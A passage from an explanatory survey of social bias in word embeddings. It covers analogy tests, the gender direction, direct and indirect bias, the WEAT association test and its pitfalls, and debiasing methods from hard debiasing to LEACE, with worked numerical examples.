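| sewing, carpentry | 9 | 2 |
| nurse, surgeon | 9 | 1 |
| cupcakes, pizzas | 6 | 1 |
| hairdresser, barber | 5 | 6 |
| handbag, briefcase | 3 | 8 |
| queen, king | 0 | 10 |

The paper describes the 29 stereotyped pairs as those with five or more votes, but its full list has 38 such pairs, and 29 with six or more. The stereotyped share is therefore 25% if the threshold is five votes and 19% if it is six.

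The program picked the 150 pairs most closely aligned with gender out of nearly 350 million possible ones, so neither figure is the share of the vocabulary that is biased. The instructions may also have influenced the votes, since they gave "doctor" for men and "nurse" for women as an example of a stereotype. In the workshop paper, which used 1,000 pairs, the stereotyped share was 21%, and about half the pairs received no stereotype votes.

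### Why the answer could not be "doctor"

Standard analogy programs exclude the words in the question from their answers, so they cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …" with "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. In *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) removed this restriction and reran the best-known examples on Google's vectors.

| Question | Answer, question words barred | Answer, question words allowed |
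|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The restriction on returning input words exists because "man" and "woman" have similar vectors, so subtracting one and adding the other usually gives a result close to the starting word. Suppose that "doctor" is (−0.2, 5) and "nurse" is (2, 4), where the first number stands for femaleness and the second for medicine, and that going from "man" to "woman" adds 0.6 to the first number. Starting from "doctor", the result is (0.4, 5), which has a cosine of 0.993 with "doctor" and 0.927 with "nurse". A program that is not allowed to return "doctor" will return "nurse", even though "doctor" is the closer match.

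Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, had already warned that the method can give a correct answer merely because two words are close neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention in an appendix that the program had to name a different occupation from the one it was given, but someone who knows only their paper's title would not realise this.

The objection weakens both the title analogy and the one about fathers, mothers and nurses, which relies on the same arithmetic. No worker rated the title analogy, because "computer programmer" was not among the 50,000 most frequent entries and so could not appear in the 150 pairs.

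However, an answer of "doctor" does not show that the vectors are unbiased. With the restriction removed, the program also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king". Its accuracy on a standard set of analogies, most of which have nothing to do with gender, falls from 71% to 21%. The unrestricted arithmetic tends to miss real differences between words, so it could miss a stereotype too.

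The 150 pairs have a related weakness. According to the documentation of Responsibly, an open-source toolkit that reimplements the method, the program can never pair a word with itself. But a pair such as "nurse" and "surgeon" scores high only if the difference between the two vectors runs parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". The pairs are therefore still evidence that the vectors contain stereotypes, but not of how common those stereotypes are.

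Vocabulary size can also change the answer. When Nissim and colleagues used the pair-scoring formula to find the word that relates to "doctor" as "woman" relates to "man", they got "nurse" with a vocabulary of 25,000 words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. "Gynecologist" may not be a stereotype, because the vectors could be relating doctors to their patients. When the researchers replaced "woman" with "dog" in the ordinary analogy, the answer was "veterinarian".

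Researchers who expect bias can also find it by mistake. Nissim and colleagues describe a team that looked for racial stereotypes but accidentally reversed its questions. The team reported that "black" is to "criminal" as "caucasian" is to "police", when its vectors had given the opposite.

None of this affects the positions of the occupations. Each position is calculated from one word, without a search or forbidden answers, so "nurse" could score zero. Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases and object only to using analogies to demonstrate them.

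### A gender direction from ten word pairs

A single pair of words is a noisy measure of gender. "Man" can also be an exclamation or a verb, and "grandfather" can mean exempting someone from a new rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs:

- she, he
- her, his
- woman, man
- Mary, John
- herself, himself
- daughter, son
- mother, father
- gal, guy
- girl, boy
- female, male

If gender were the only difference within each pair, subtracting the male word from the female word would give the same vector ten times. In practice, the ten differences point in somewhat different directions. Principal component analysis finds the line that best fits them all. If d₁ to d₁₀ are the differences, the gender direction g is the vector u of length 1 that maximises

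(u · d₁)² + (u · d₂)² + … + (u · d₁₀)²

Each term is the squared length of the part of one difference that lies along u. The analysis then finds the next best line at right angles to the first, and so on.

Ordinary principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the data. Doing this to the ten differences would remove most of what they share, which is gender. The original code avoids this problem by measuring both words of a pair from the midpoint between them, so the average is already zero. Responsibly's developers noticed this in the code, although the paper's description of the step leaves it out. Using the midpoint also corrects for pairs that are off-centre. For instance, "male" lies slightly on the female side, perhaps because writers specify "male nurse" but seldom "male surgeon".

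According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, the first line accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than any other line and far more than it would for random vectors. Later research mostly supports one dominant direction. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) found roughly one important gender direction in vectors trained on Wikipedia. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found a dominant first line in four large language models, using the same pairs without "Mary" and "John". But in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026), the first line accounted for only about 48% of the variation and the first five for nearly 80%, so one direction is a useful but incomplete summary of gender in the vectors.

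### Direct bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues call an association between a gender-neutral word and the gender direction "direct bias". For a set N of neutral words, they define it as

DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

where the sum runs over every word w in N. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any overlap with the gender direction counts in full, however small. At c = 1, the measure is the average absolute cosine. Three words with cosines of 0.30, −0.10 and 0.02 would have a direct bias of 0.14. Taking absolute values stops female and male associations from cancelling out.

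For 327 occupations and c = 1, the direct bias of Google's vectors was 0.08, while the Responsibly toolkit gives 0.073. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but they give no baseline. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so the measured value is less than twice what chance would produce. Real word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions, so a fairer baseline would be the average for other meaningful directions in the same embedding.

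The average can also be low even when a few words, such as "nurse", have strong gender associations. The measure ignores whether each word is associated with women or men, so it cannot show whether the associations match stereotypes. The workers' ratings provide that evidence.

### Indirect bias

Deleting "she", "he" and every other gendered word from an embedding would not remove gender entirely, because neutral words can still be close to each other through a shared association with gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this "indirect bias". To illustrate it, they placed the occupations on the line between "softball" and "football" and looked at the five most extreme at each end.

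To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, they removed the part of each vector that lies along the gender direction, rescaled what was left to length 1 and measured the similarity again. If w⊥ and v⊥ are what remains of the vectors w and v, the share due to gender is

β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|) ] / (w · v)

| Closest to "softball" | Share due to gender | Closest to "football" | Share due to gender |
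|---|---|---|---|
| pitcher | −1% | footballer | 2% |
| bookkeeper | 20% | businessman | 31% |
| receptionist | 67% | pundit | 10% |
| registered nurse | 29% | maestro | 42% |
| waitress | 35% | cleric | 2% |

Pitchers play softball, so gender contributes almost nothing to the similarity between the vectors for "pitcher" and "softball". Receptionists have no such connection to the sport, and gender accounts for two thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

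Two of the ten words, "waitress" and "businessman", are poor examples because they are gendered by definition, and the team's own list of gender-specific words includes both. The percentage can also be large when the similarity between two words is small. In *Word Bias*, "softball" and "receptionist" have cosines of 0.26 and 0.33 with the line from "he" to "she". If their cosines with the ten-pair direction are about the same, a share of 67% implies that the cosine between the two words was only about 0.12, and falls to 0.04 once the gender component is removed. The example shows that indirect bias exists, but one pair of sports is not enough to establish how widespread it is. George and Chew (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, later built tests for such associations and found more of them.

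### Whether the vectors exaggerate the text

Bolukbasi and colleagues warn that embeddings can amplify stereotypes as well as reflect them. Word counts are a poor way to check this, because writers tend to mention what is unusual. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", so a count of these phrases would suggest that nursing is a male job. Word2vec, however, learns from all the words around "nurse" and places it closer to "female".

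Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, used a purpose-built measure to compare word vectors with their training text. On average, word2vec's skip-gram method made most words no more gendered than they were in the text, but it strengthened the gender association of words that were already gender-stereotyped. The warning about amplification therefore seems right for words like "nurse", but not for the vocabulary as a whole.

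A program that uses the vectors can also amplify their bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a search for computer science students that returns two web pages, identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. A search engine that used these vectors could rank John's page higher, because "John" lies closer to computing terms. In the workshop paper, the researchers write that they did not know whether any major search engine used word embeddings.

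## The association test for gender and race in word vectors

Researchers can compute a gender direction because English has pairs such as "she" and "he" that differ in little except gender, but it has no such pairs for race. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan avoided the need for pairs by comparing whole sets of words. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) became the most common test of its kind.

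### From reaction times to cosines

WEAT copies the design of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. In one version, people sort the names of flowers and insects, along with pleasant and unpleasant words, as fast as they can. They respond faster when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association.

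WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction times, which word vectors don't have. It needs two sets of target words of equal size, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the test of gender and careers, X contains eight male names, such as "John" and "Paul", and Y contains eight female names, such as "Amy" and "Joan". A contains career words, such as "salary" and "office", and B contains family words, such as "home" and "wedding".

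Each target word w gets a score, which is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

If "John" has an average cosine of 0.25 with the career words and 0.15 with the family words, its score is 0.10. The effect size compares the scores of the two target sets:

d = [mean s(x) − mean s(y)] / standard deviation of s over all target words

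Suppose the test uses only four names. "John" scores 0.10, "Paul" 0.06, "Amy" −0.04 and "Joan" −0.08. The male names average 0.08 and the female names −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The four scores have a standard deviation of about 0.073, so the effect size is 0.14 / 0.073, or about 1.9.

By convention, psychologists call 0.8 a large effect, but the cosines behind this one are small. Scores ten times smaller would give the same effect size, because the standard deviation would shrink too. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strong the associations are. It also cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when every word in a set has the same score. (These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words. Dividing by one less, as is usual for samples, would lower the example to about 1.7.)

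A permutation test checks whether the difference could be due to chance. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and finds the share of splits that give a larger difference than the original one. Four names allow only six splits, too few to be convincing, while sixteen names allow 12,870.

Two sets of 32 names can be pooled and split again into equal sets in more than a billion billion ways. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 of these splits at random, fitted a bell curve to the results and calculated the p-value from its tail. A p-value such as 10⁻⁸ is an extrapolation, because 100,000 splits are too few to measure so small a probability directly.

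### Results for gender and race

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, then repeated them on the Google News vectors. They took the word lists from earlier psychological studies, which limited their freedom to choose words that would produce a striking result. Here are the effect sizes for five of the tests.

| Target words | Attribute words | People (IAT) | Web vectors | Google News vectors |
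|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Science, arts | Male terms, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

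A positive number means the first target set is associated with the first attribute set, as the stereotype predicts. All ten tests gave significant results on the web vectors, and all but the age test did on the Google News vectors. The gender results hardly differ between the two sets of vectors, but the racial effect is less than half as large in Google News. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the weaker replications to rare names, which have noisier vectors in the smaller collection of text.

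Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing IAT and WEAT effect sizes directly. An IAT effect size depends on how much responses vary between people and trials, while a WEAT effect size depends on how much scores vary between words. The table therefore does not show that the vectors are more biased than people about careers.

They also tested names from a hiring experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the applicants' names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. These names were also more strongly associated with pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 in the web vectors and 1.24 in Google News. Employers may have the same associations, but web pages are poor evidence of what they were thinking.

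The unpleasant words include "jail" and "poverty", and the pleasant words include "diploma", so some of the racial effect could come from text about unequal living conditions rather than hostile descriptions of people. A shorter list, with words such as "joy" and "nasty", mostly avoids this problem. With that list, the effect sizes for the résumé names were smaller, at 1.28 and 0.72, but still significant. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used much larger sets of words from a psychological dictionary and also found that European American names were more strongly associated with pleasantness than African American names. It found no clear difference in pleasantness between male and female names.

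Agreement with the IAT shows that the vectors contain associations that psychologists have measured in people. This agreement is weaker evidence about discrimination, because the IAT predicts behaviour only modestly. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, compare two reviews that put the average correlation at 0.236 and 0.148, and argue that even effects this small can matter across a whole society.

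### Occupations and a century of text

Caliskan and colleagues also measured how much closer the words for 50 occupations were to eight female terms than to eight male terms. This difference had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of American workers in each occupation in 2015. For 50 names that both men and women have, the correlation with women's share of the people with each name was 0.84.

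*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018), by a Stanford team, applied the idea to history. It used separate vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on books and other American texts. (Nikhil Garg is not the Garg who worked on Google's dialect classifier.) The team averaged the vectors of words for women, such as "she" and "female", and did the same for men. It then measured which average each occupation's vector was closer to.

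In the Google News vectors, the gender balance of an occupation explained 50% of the variation in this measure (r² = 0.499, a correlation of about 0.71). The share was 81% in Caliskan's web vectors, but the two teams used different vectors, occupations and formulas. Within single decades, the share was as low as 12%. The average association of occupations with men weakened from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered those occupations.

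The fit was worse for ethnicity, which the Stanford team measured with surnames. Employment explained 28% of the variation for Hispanic names and 6.5% for Asian names. "Smith" was the occupation most associated with white people, presumably because so many have that surname, and the team left it out of the comparison with the census. Black and white Americans share too many surnames for the method to work, so the study does not cover Black Americans. Caliskan's racial tests avoided this problem by using first names.

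The adjectives most associated with women changed from "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910 to "maternal", "morbid" and "artificial" in 1990. The largest shift from one decade to the next came between the 1960s and the 1970s, when the women's movement was at its height. Words for competence, such as "logical", slowly became more associated with women after 1960, while words for appearance showed no reliable trend. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910, and "inhibited" and "passive" in 1990.

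Garg and colleagues compared some of these associations with surveys from 1933 to 1969 in which Princeton students rated stereotypes of Chinese people. The ratings explained about 15% of the variation in the vectors. Changes in the ratings explained 47% of the changes in the vectors, but this comparison used at most 15 adjectives. The vectors therefore seem better suited to showing broad shifts than to ranking individual words, as the team also warns. The views in published books may also differ from what most people thought at the time.

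### Biased or accurate

If the vector for "nurse" is close to the one for "she" because most nurses are women, it is debatable whether the vector is biased. Caliskan and colleagues describe the occupation results as "veridical", meaning true to the facts. Narayanan explains in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about a draft of the paper, that the team uses "bias" in a morally neutral sense. The term covers prejudices, facts about the world and harmless preferences such as liking flowers, which an algorithm cannot easily distinguish.

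On this view, a program that did not associate nurses with women would understand less about the text it reads. Narayanan writes that "debiasing" a model "necessarily harms meaning". He proposes leaving the vectors alone and adding a separate component to control how a system acts on them, much as people can know a stereotype and choose not to act on it.

The computer scientist Hal Daumé objected in a comment under the post, accepting that "doctor" and "male" are correlated but saying he did not think "male" was part of what "doctor" means. Bryson replied that a word's meaning is exactly the expectations people have for its use, though she conceded that "all bias is meaning" might go too far. Their disagreement is partly about definitions. If a writer describes a doctor without mentioning gender, a reader who assumes the doctor is a man is adding information that is not in the text, even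 if the guess is reasonable.

There is also evidence that the vectors contain more than employment facts. Garg's team found that stereotype ratings Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from online workers explained 66% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 45% for actual employment in the same occupations. When an occupation was more stereotypically female than its workforce would predict, its vector also tended to be closer to words for women (a correlation of 0.81). When the team put both measures into one regression in a 2017 preprint of the study (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues), only the stereotype ratings remained significant.

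A high correlation with the census does not show that the associations are the right size, because the correlation would still be 0.90 if every occupation's score doubled. A better check is whether occupations with equal numbers of women and men are neutral. In the Google News vectors they were close to neutral, but in every decade of the historical vectors they were closer to words for men. Word2vec can also amplify a stereotype. In the Wikipedia vectors that Ethayarajh and colleagues trained, the association of "nurse" with women was more than five times as strong as in the training text.

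The argument from accuracy also does not apply to the racial results, because no census data could show that one group's names are more pleasant than another's. At most, the vectors accurately reflect how people write about those groups, which could include prejudice.

Even a correct average can lead to a wrong statement about a person. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". Caliskan and colleagues found that Google Translate rendered "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The program assigned each person a gender based on occupation and presented it as fact. The example does not prove that word vectors caused this.

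Comparisons between countries have not settled how closely text follows social conditions. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied WEAT to more than 70 languages and found stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. This would be surprising if the stereotypes mainly reflected women's lack of opportunity, but they might instead reflect men and women choosing more different careers in those countries. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared 25 languages with the IAT results of 656,636 people and found that gender associations in a language strongly predicted those of its speakers. This correlation could arise because language shapes people's associations or because their associations shape the language.

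### How the choice of words can decide the result

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that a researcher can get almost any result from WEAT by choosing the right attribute words. In their vectors, "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had the maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0.

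These extreme numbers come from using only one word in each target set. With two target words, the standard deviation is always half the difference between their scores, so the effect size must be 2 or −2, however small the difference. The two words can be divided between the sets in only two ways, and the formula counts only divisions that score higher than the real one, so the p-value must be 0 or 0.5. Counting the real division as well, as statisticians often do, would turn the 0 into 0.5 and remove the apparent significance.

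The example is a good reason to distrust a WEAT result whose word lists are short or were chosen for that particular test. It does not overturn the results of Caliskan and colleagues, who used at least six words per set because single words are noisy.

Another flaw affects longer lists too. A cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, and in these embeddings a vector's length depends on how common the word is. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 1 and a dot product of 1 with the vectors for both "pleasant" and "unpleasant". If those vectors have lengths 2 and 2.5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so the word gets a score of 0.1 although its dot products are equal.

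Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this seldom matters for gender, since words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. The racial tests are more vulnerable to distortion because pleasant and unpleasant words are not naturally balanced in frequency. But some of the distortion should cancel out, because WEAT compares two sets of names against the same attribute words.

They propose a replacement, the relational inner product association, which takes the inner product of a word's vector and a gender direction without dividing by the word vector's length. But it requires paired words, and George and Chew point out that the choice of pairing can change the scores considerably. This makes it hard to apply to race, because names have no natural partners.

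A significant WEAT result also shows only a relative difference between the two sets of names, as *ML-EAT* (2024) emphasises. For example, male names could be much closer to career words than to family words, and female names slightly closer. The effect size could still be large, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the vectors associate women with family. Publishing the average score for each set of names would prevent this mistake.

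### Newer text and speech models

Researchers still use WEAT on current models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied it to the Gemma and Qwen3 embedding models, using 20 job postings that stressed qualities such as assertiveness and 20 that stressed qualities such as caring. It found the expected gender stereotypes both for job titles alone and for full descriptions. The reported p-value of 0.0005 is about the smallest that 2,000 random divisions can produce.

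WEAT works best when vectors point in all directions about equally, so that unrelated words have a cosine near 0. Newer embeddings can violate this assumption. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports that the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors in GPT-2 is 0.997. Almost all the vectors therefore look similar to one another, and a few dominant dimensions can determine the scores.

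Their correction subtracts the average vector and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They ran the ten original tests on seven models before and after this step. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost significance, and some effect sizes rose while others fell. The corrected vectors of the most distorted models also matched human judgements of similarity better, which is a reason to prefer them. But no independent measure of the true bias exists, so the better match does not prove that every changed result is now right.

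*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* placed the association test's words in simple sentences and found mixed evidence of bias in models that produce one vector per sentence. The paper cautions that the test can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none, and that a bias found with one set of sentences may not appear with another.

The speech version of the test replaces words with recordings. *Emo-bias* (2024) used it to compare clips of women and men with clips that sound positive or negative, after averaging each clip's vectors across the model's layers. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024) tested three kinds of bias and found the largest effects for gender. Bias also tended to grow later in training. These results should be interpreted carefully because recordings contain pitch and loudness as well as social cues. If cheerful speech is higher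 in pitch, for example, it could resemble women's voices because of pitch rather than a stereotype.

An association score for a speech model also does not show how accurately the model handles each group. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, tested accuracy directly by training small recognisers on the vectors from each layer. Results were already worse for some groups of speakers in the first layers. For speech recognition, the gaps between groups were widest in the layers with the lowest overall error, even in models fine-tuned for that task. For identifying individual speakers, the gaps were instead narrowest in the layers with the lowest error.

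Chatbots can take a test closer to the original IAT because they can sort words themselves. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which a model labels each career or family word with a name such as "Ben" or "Julia". The score is the sum of the shares of stereotypical choices in the two categories, minus 1. A model that labeled seven of eight career words "Ben" and six of eight family words "Julia" would score 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. Researchers can also use this test on commercial models whose vectors are secret, because it doesn't require access to them.

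## Attempts to remove gender from word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a method called hard debiasing in the 2016 paper that described the stereotypes in Google's news vectors. If most of an embedding's gender information lies along one line, removing each vector's component along that line should make the vectors neutral. The method succeeds by their own measure of bias, but much of the stereotyped pattern remains elsewhere in the vectors.

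### Hard debiasing step by step

The method needs a list of words that should keep their gender, such as "mother" and "waitress". Bolukbasi and colleagues found 218 of them using dictionary definitions. They then trained a classifier on that list and ran it on Google's full vocabulary, which brought the total to 6,449. The method treats every other word, including "nurse", as neutral. The classifier's F-score was only about 0.63, so the longer list probably includes some neutral words and misses some gendered ones.

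Next, the program removes the gender component from each neutral word. If g is the gender direction computed from ten word pairs, with length 1, the new vector for a word w is

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The dot product w · g measures how far the word vector w extends along the gender direction g. Once that component is subtracted, dividing the remaining vector by its length makes its length 1 again.

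In an invented three-dimensional example, the first number in each word's vector represents gender, negative for female and positive for male, and the other two represent other aspects of meaning.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |
| receptionist | (−0.6, 0.48, −0.64) | (0, 0.6, −0.8) |
| programmer | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| engineer | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

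All four occupations now score zero on gender. But "nurse" may still be closer to "she" or to "he", because those two words can differ in more than gender. Suppose "she" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and "he" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The new vector for "nurse" has a dot product of 0.48 with "she" and 0.64 with "he", so it is now closer to "he".

The last step, equalising, corrects this. The program averages the two words of a pair and removes the gender component from the average, which gives a vector ν. It then places the two words on opposite sides of ν:

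ν ± √(1 − |ν|²) g

In the example, ν is (0, 0.7, 0), "she" becomes (−0.71, 0.7, 0), and "he" becomes (0.71, 0.7, 0). "Nurse" now has a dot product of 0.56 with both.

Equalising can also erase useful distinctions, such as the verb sense of "grandfather", which "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a version that changes the vectors less, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

### Effects on analogies and benchmarks

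After hard debiasing, crowd workers judged 6% of a new set of 150 word pairs to be stereotyped, down from 19%, and the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. The program now completed "he is to doctor as she is to …" with "physician" instead of "nurse".

The vectors also did about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Their agreement with human ratings of word similarity went from 62.3 to 62.4 on one test and from 54.5 to 54.1 on another. Accuracy on a set of analogies stayed at 57.0%.

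Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, found more damage when they tested gendered words directly, using analogies that should survive debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On vectors trained on news text, the error rate rose from 9.3% before hard debiasing to 27.1% after the best version of it. General benchmarks can miss this loss because most of their questions don't involve gender.

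Bolukbasi and colleagues also wanted to reduce indirect bias between neutral words. They had no way to measure how much there really was, so they returned to the "softball" example. After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" among the five occupations closest to "softball". "Bookkeeper" stayed on the list, falling only from second place to fourth.

### Gender-neutral GloVe

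Hard debiasing edits word vectors after they have been trained. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) instead changed how the GloVe method learns them, so that most of the gender information would collect in the last number of each vector. Users can delete that number to get neutral vectors, or keep it for work that needs the information, such as medical research.

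GloVe normally adjusts its vectors to fit counts of how often words occur near each other. Zhao and colleagues added two goals to the training. One pushes words that are male or female by definition towards opposite values of the last number. The other penalises neutral words for any gender in their remaining numbers, by adding up

(v · w)²

over all neutral words, where w is the word's vector without its last number and v is a gender direction that the program recalculates during training.

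The average size of the gender component in occupation words was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe vectors, 0.052 in the gender-neutral ones and 0.019 after hard debiasing. But the gender-neutral vectors were better at telling real gender pairs from stereotypes. Each test question offered four word pairs, such as "waiter" and "waitress" or "doctor" and "nurse", and the right answer was the pair whose words differ in gender by definition. The gender-neutral vectors were correct 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for hard debiasing. Most of these pairs had appeared in training. On 40 questions built from two unseen pairs, the figures were 75% and 25%, but two pairs are too few to establish how large the advantage is.

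### Stereotyped words still cluster together

In the three-dimensional example, the third number is negative for the two stereotypically female occupations and positive for the two stereotypically male ones. It could stand for something like working with people or with machines. Hard debiasing does not change it. The cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" was 0.97 before debiasing and 0.96 after, while the cosine between "nurse" and "engineer" went from −0.36 to 0. A program can still sort the four words by stereotype without any information from the gender axis.

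In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that this happens in real embeddings. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and used k-means to sort the words' debiased vectors into two clusters. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. For each occupation, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours were male-biased in the original vectors, and correlated this count with the occupation's own original bias.

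| Test | Google News vectors, before → after hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe → gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match original gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation for occupations | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

Random guessing would score 50% in the first two rows. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the two methods mostly hide the bias. They consider a word's closeness to "he" or "she" less dangerous than a program that learns from some implicitly gendered words and generalises to others. For example, a résumé classifier could learn to penalise words typical of women's résumés without using pronouns.

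However, the clustering partly reflects topic. The female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male words included "teammates" and "knee surgery". Any useful embedding would separate these, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had explicitly aimed to preserve associations within subjects such as fashion and football. Hall Maudslay and colleagues similarly point out that "engineer" and "car" may be related for reasons that have little to do with gender.

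The result for occupations is harder to dismiss, because it covers only words that a hiring program might use. But even occupation words can be close to each other for legitimate reasons. "Chemist" should be close to other scientific occupations, and if those originally leaned male, the measure will still count "chemist" as male. The tests therefore show that a program can recover the stereotypes, but not how much of the remaining pattern should be removed.

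Subtracting more gender directions computed from the same word pairs does not help much. Kresin and colleagues removed increasing numbers of these directions from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. Direct bias fell almost to zero after the first was removed, largely because of how the measure works. Scores on the association test changed unevenly, and removing each additional direction changed more of the words' nearest neighbours.

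### Iterative nullspace projection

A line computed from "she" and "he" may miss other directions that reveal gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find them. (Gonen and Goldberg were on the team.) The method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict whether a word leaned male or female in the original vectors. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results.
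2. Remove from every vector the component along the classifier's weights, which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeat until none does better than guessing.

In the example, the first round after hard debiasing would find the third axis. Removing it would leave "nurse" and "programmer" with the same vector, (0, 0.8, 0), erasing both the stereotype and the difference between the jobs. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so each removal loses much less information.

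Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of their method on GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. The words no longer clustered by gender, and three association tests using names no longer showed significant stereotypes. Learning the directions to remove from data also worked better than choosing them by hand. A linear classifier was right 54.4% of the time after ten learned directions were removed, compared with 80.7% after the directions of ten word pairs were removed.

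The protection applies only to linear classifiers. A small neural network still identified the original gender lean of 85.0% of the words. The type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used is also nonlinear but did no better than chance, so the failure of one nonlinear classifier does not show that the information is gone. The neighbours of occupation words also kept much of their gender pattern, though the correlation fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

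Thirty-five rounds may have been unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing only the line between the average male and average female vectors gives similar protection against linear classifiers and disturbs nearest neighbours less. The 35 rounds did better on association tests, but most of that effect came after linear classifiers had already failed, so the extra rounds may have changed the space in ways unrelated to what the classifiers had learned about gender.

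### Linear erasure in one step

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why a single step can be enough. A linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average vector. (This assumes that training minimises a convex loss, a type of error measure that most standard linear methods use.) Their method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. For a vector x, the result is

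x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this removes at most one direction.

*LEACE* deletes fewer dimensions than nullspace projection, and the difference is largest when there are many groups. When the goal was to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, a language model from Google, 20 rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, whereas *LEACE* deleted 17. After Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

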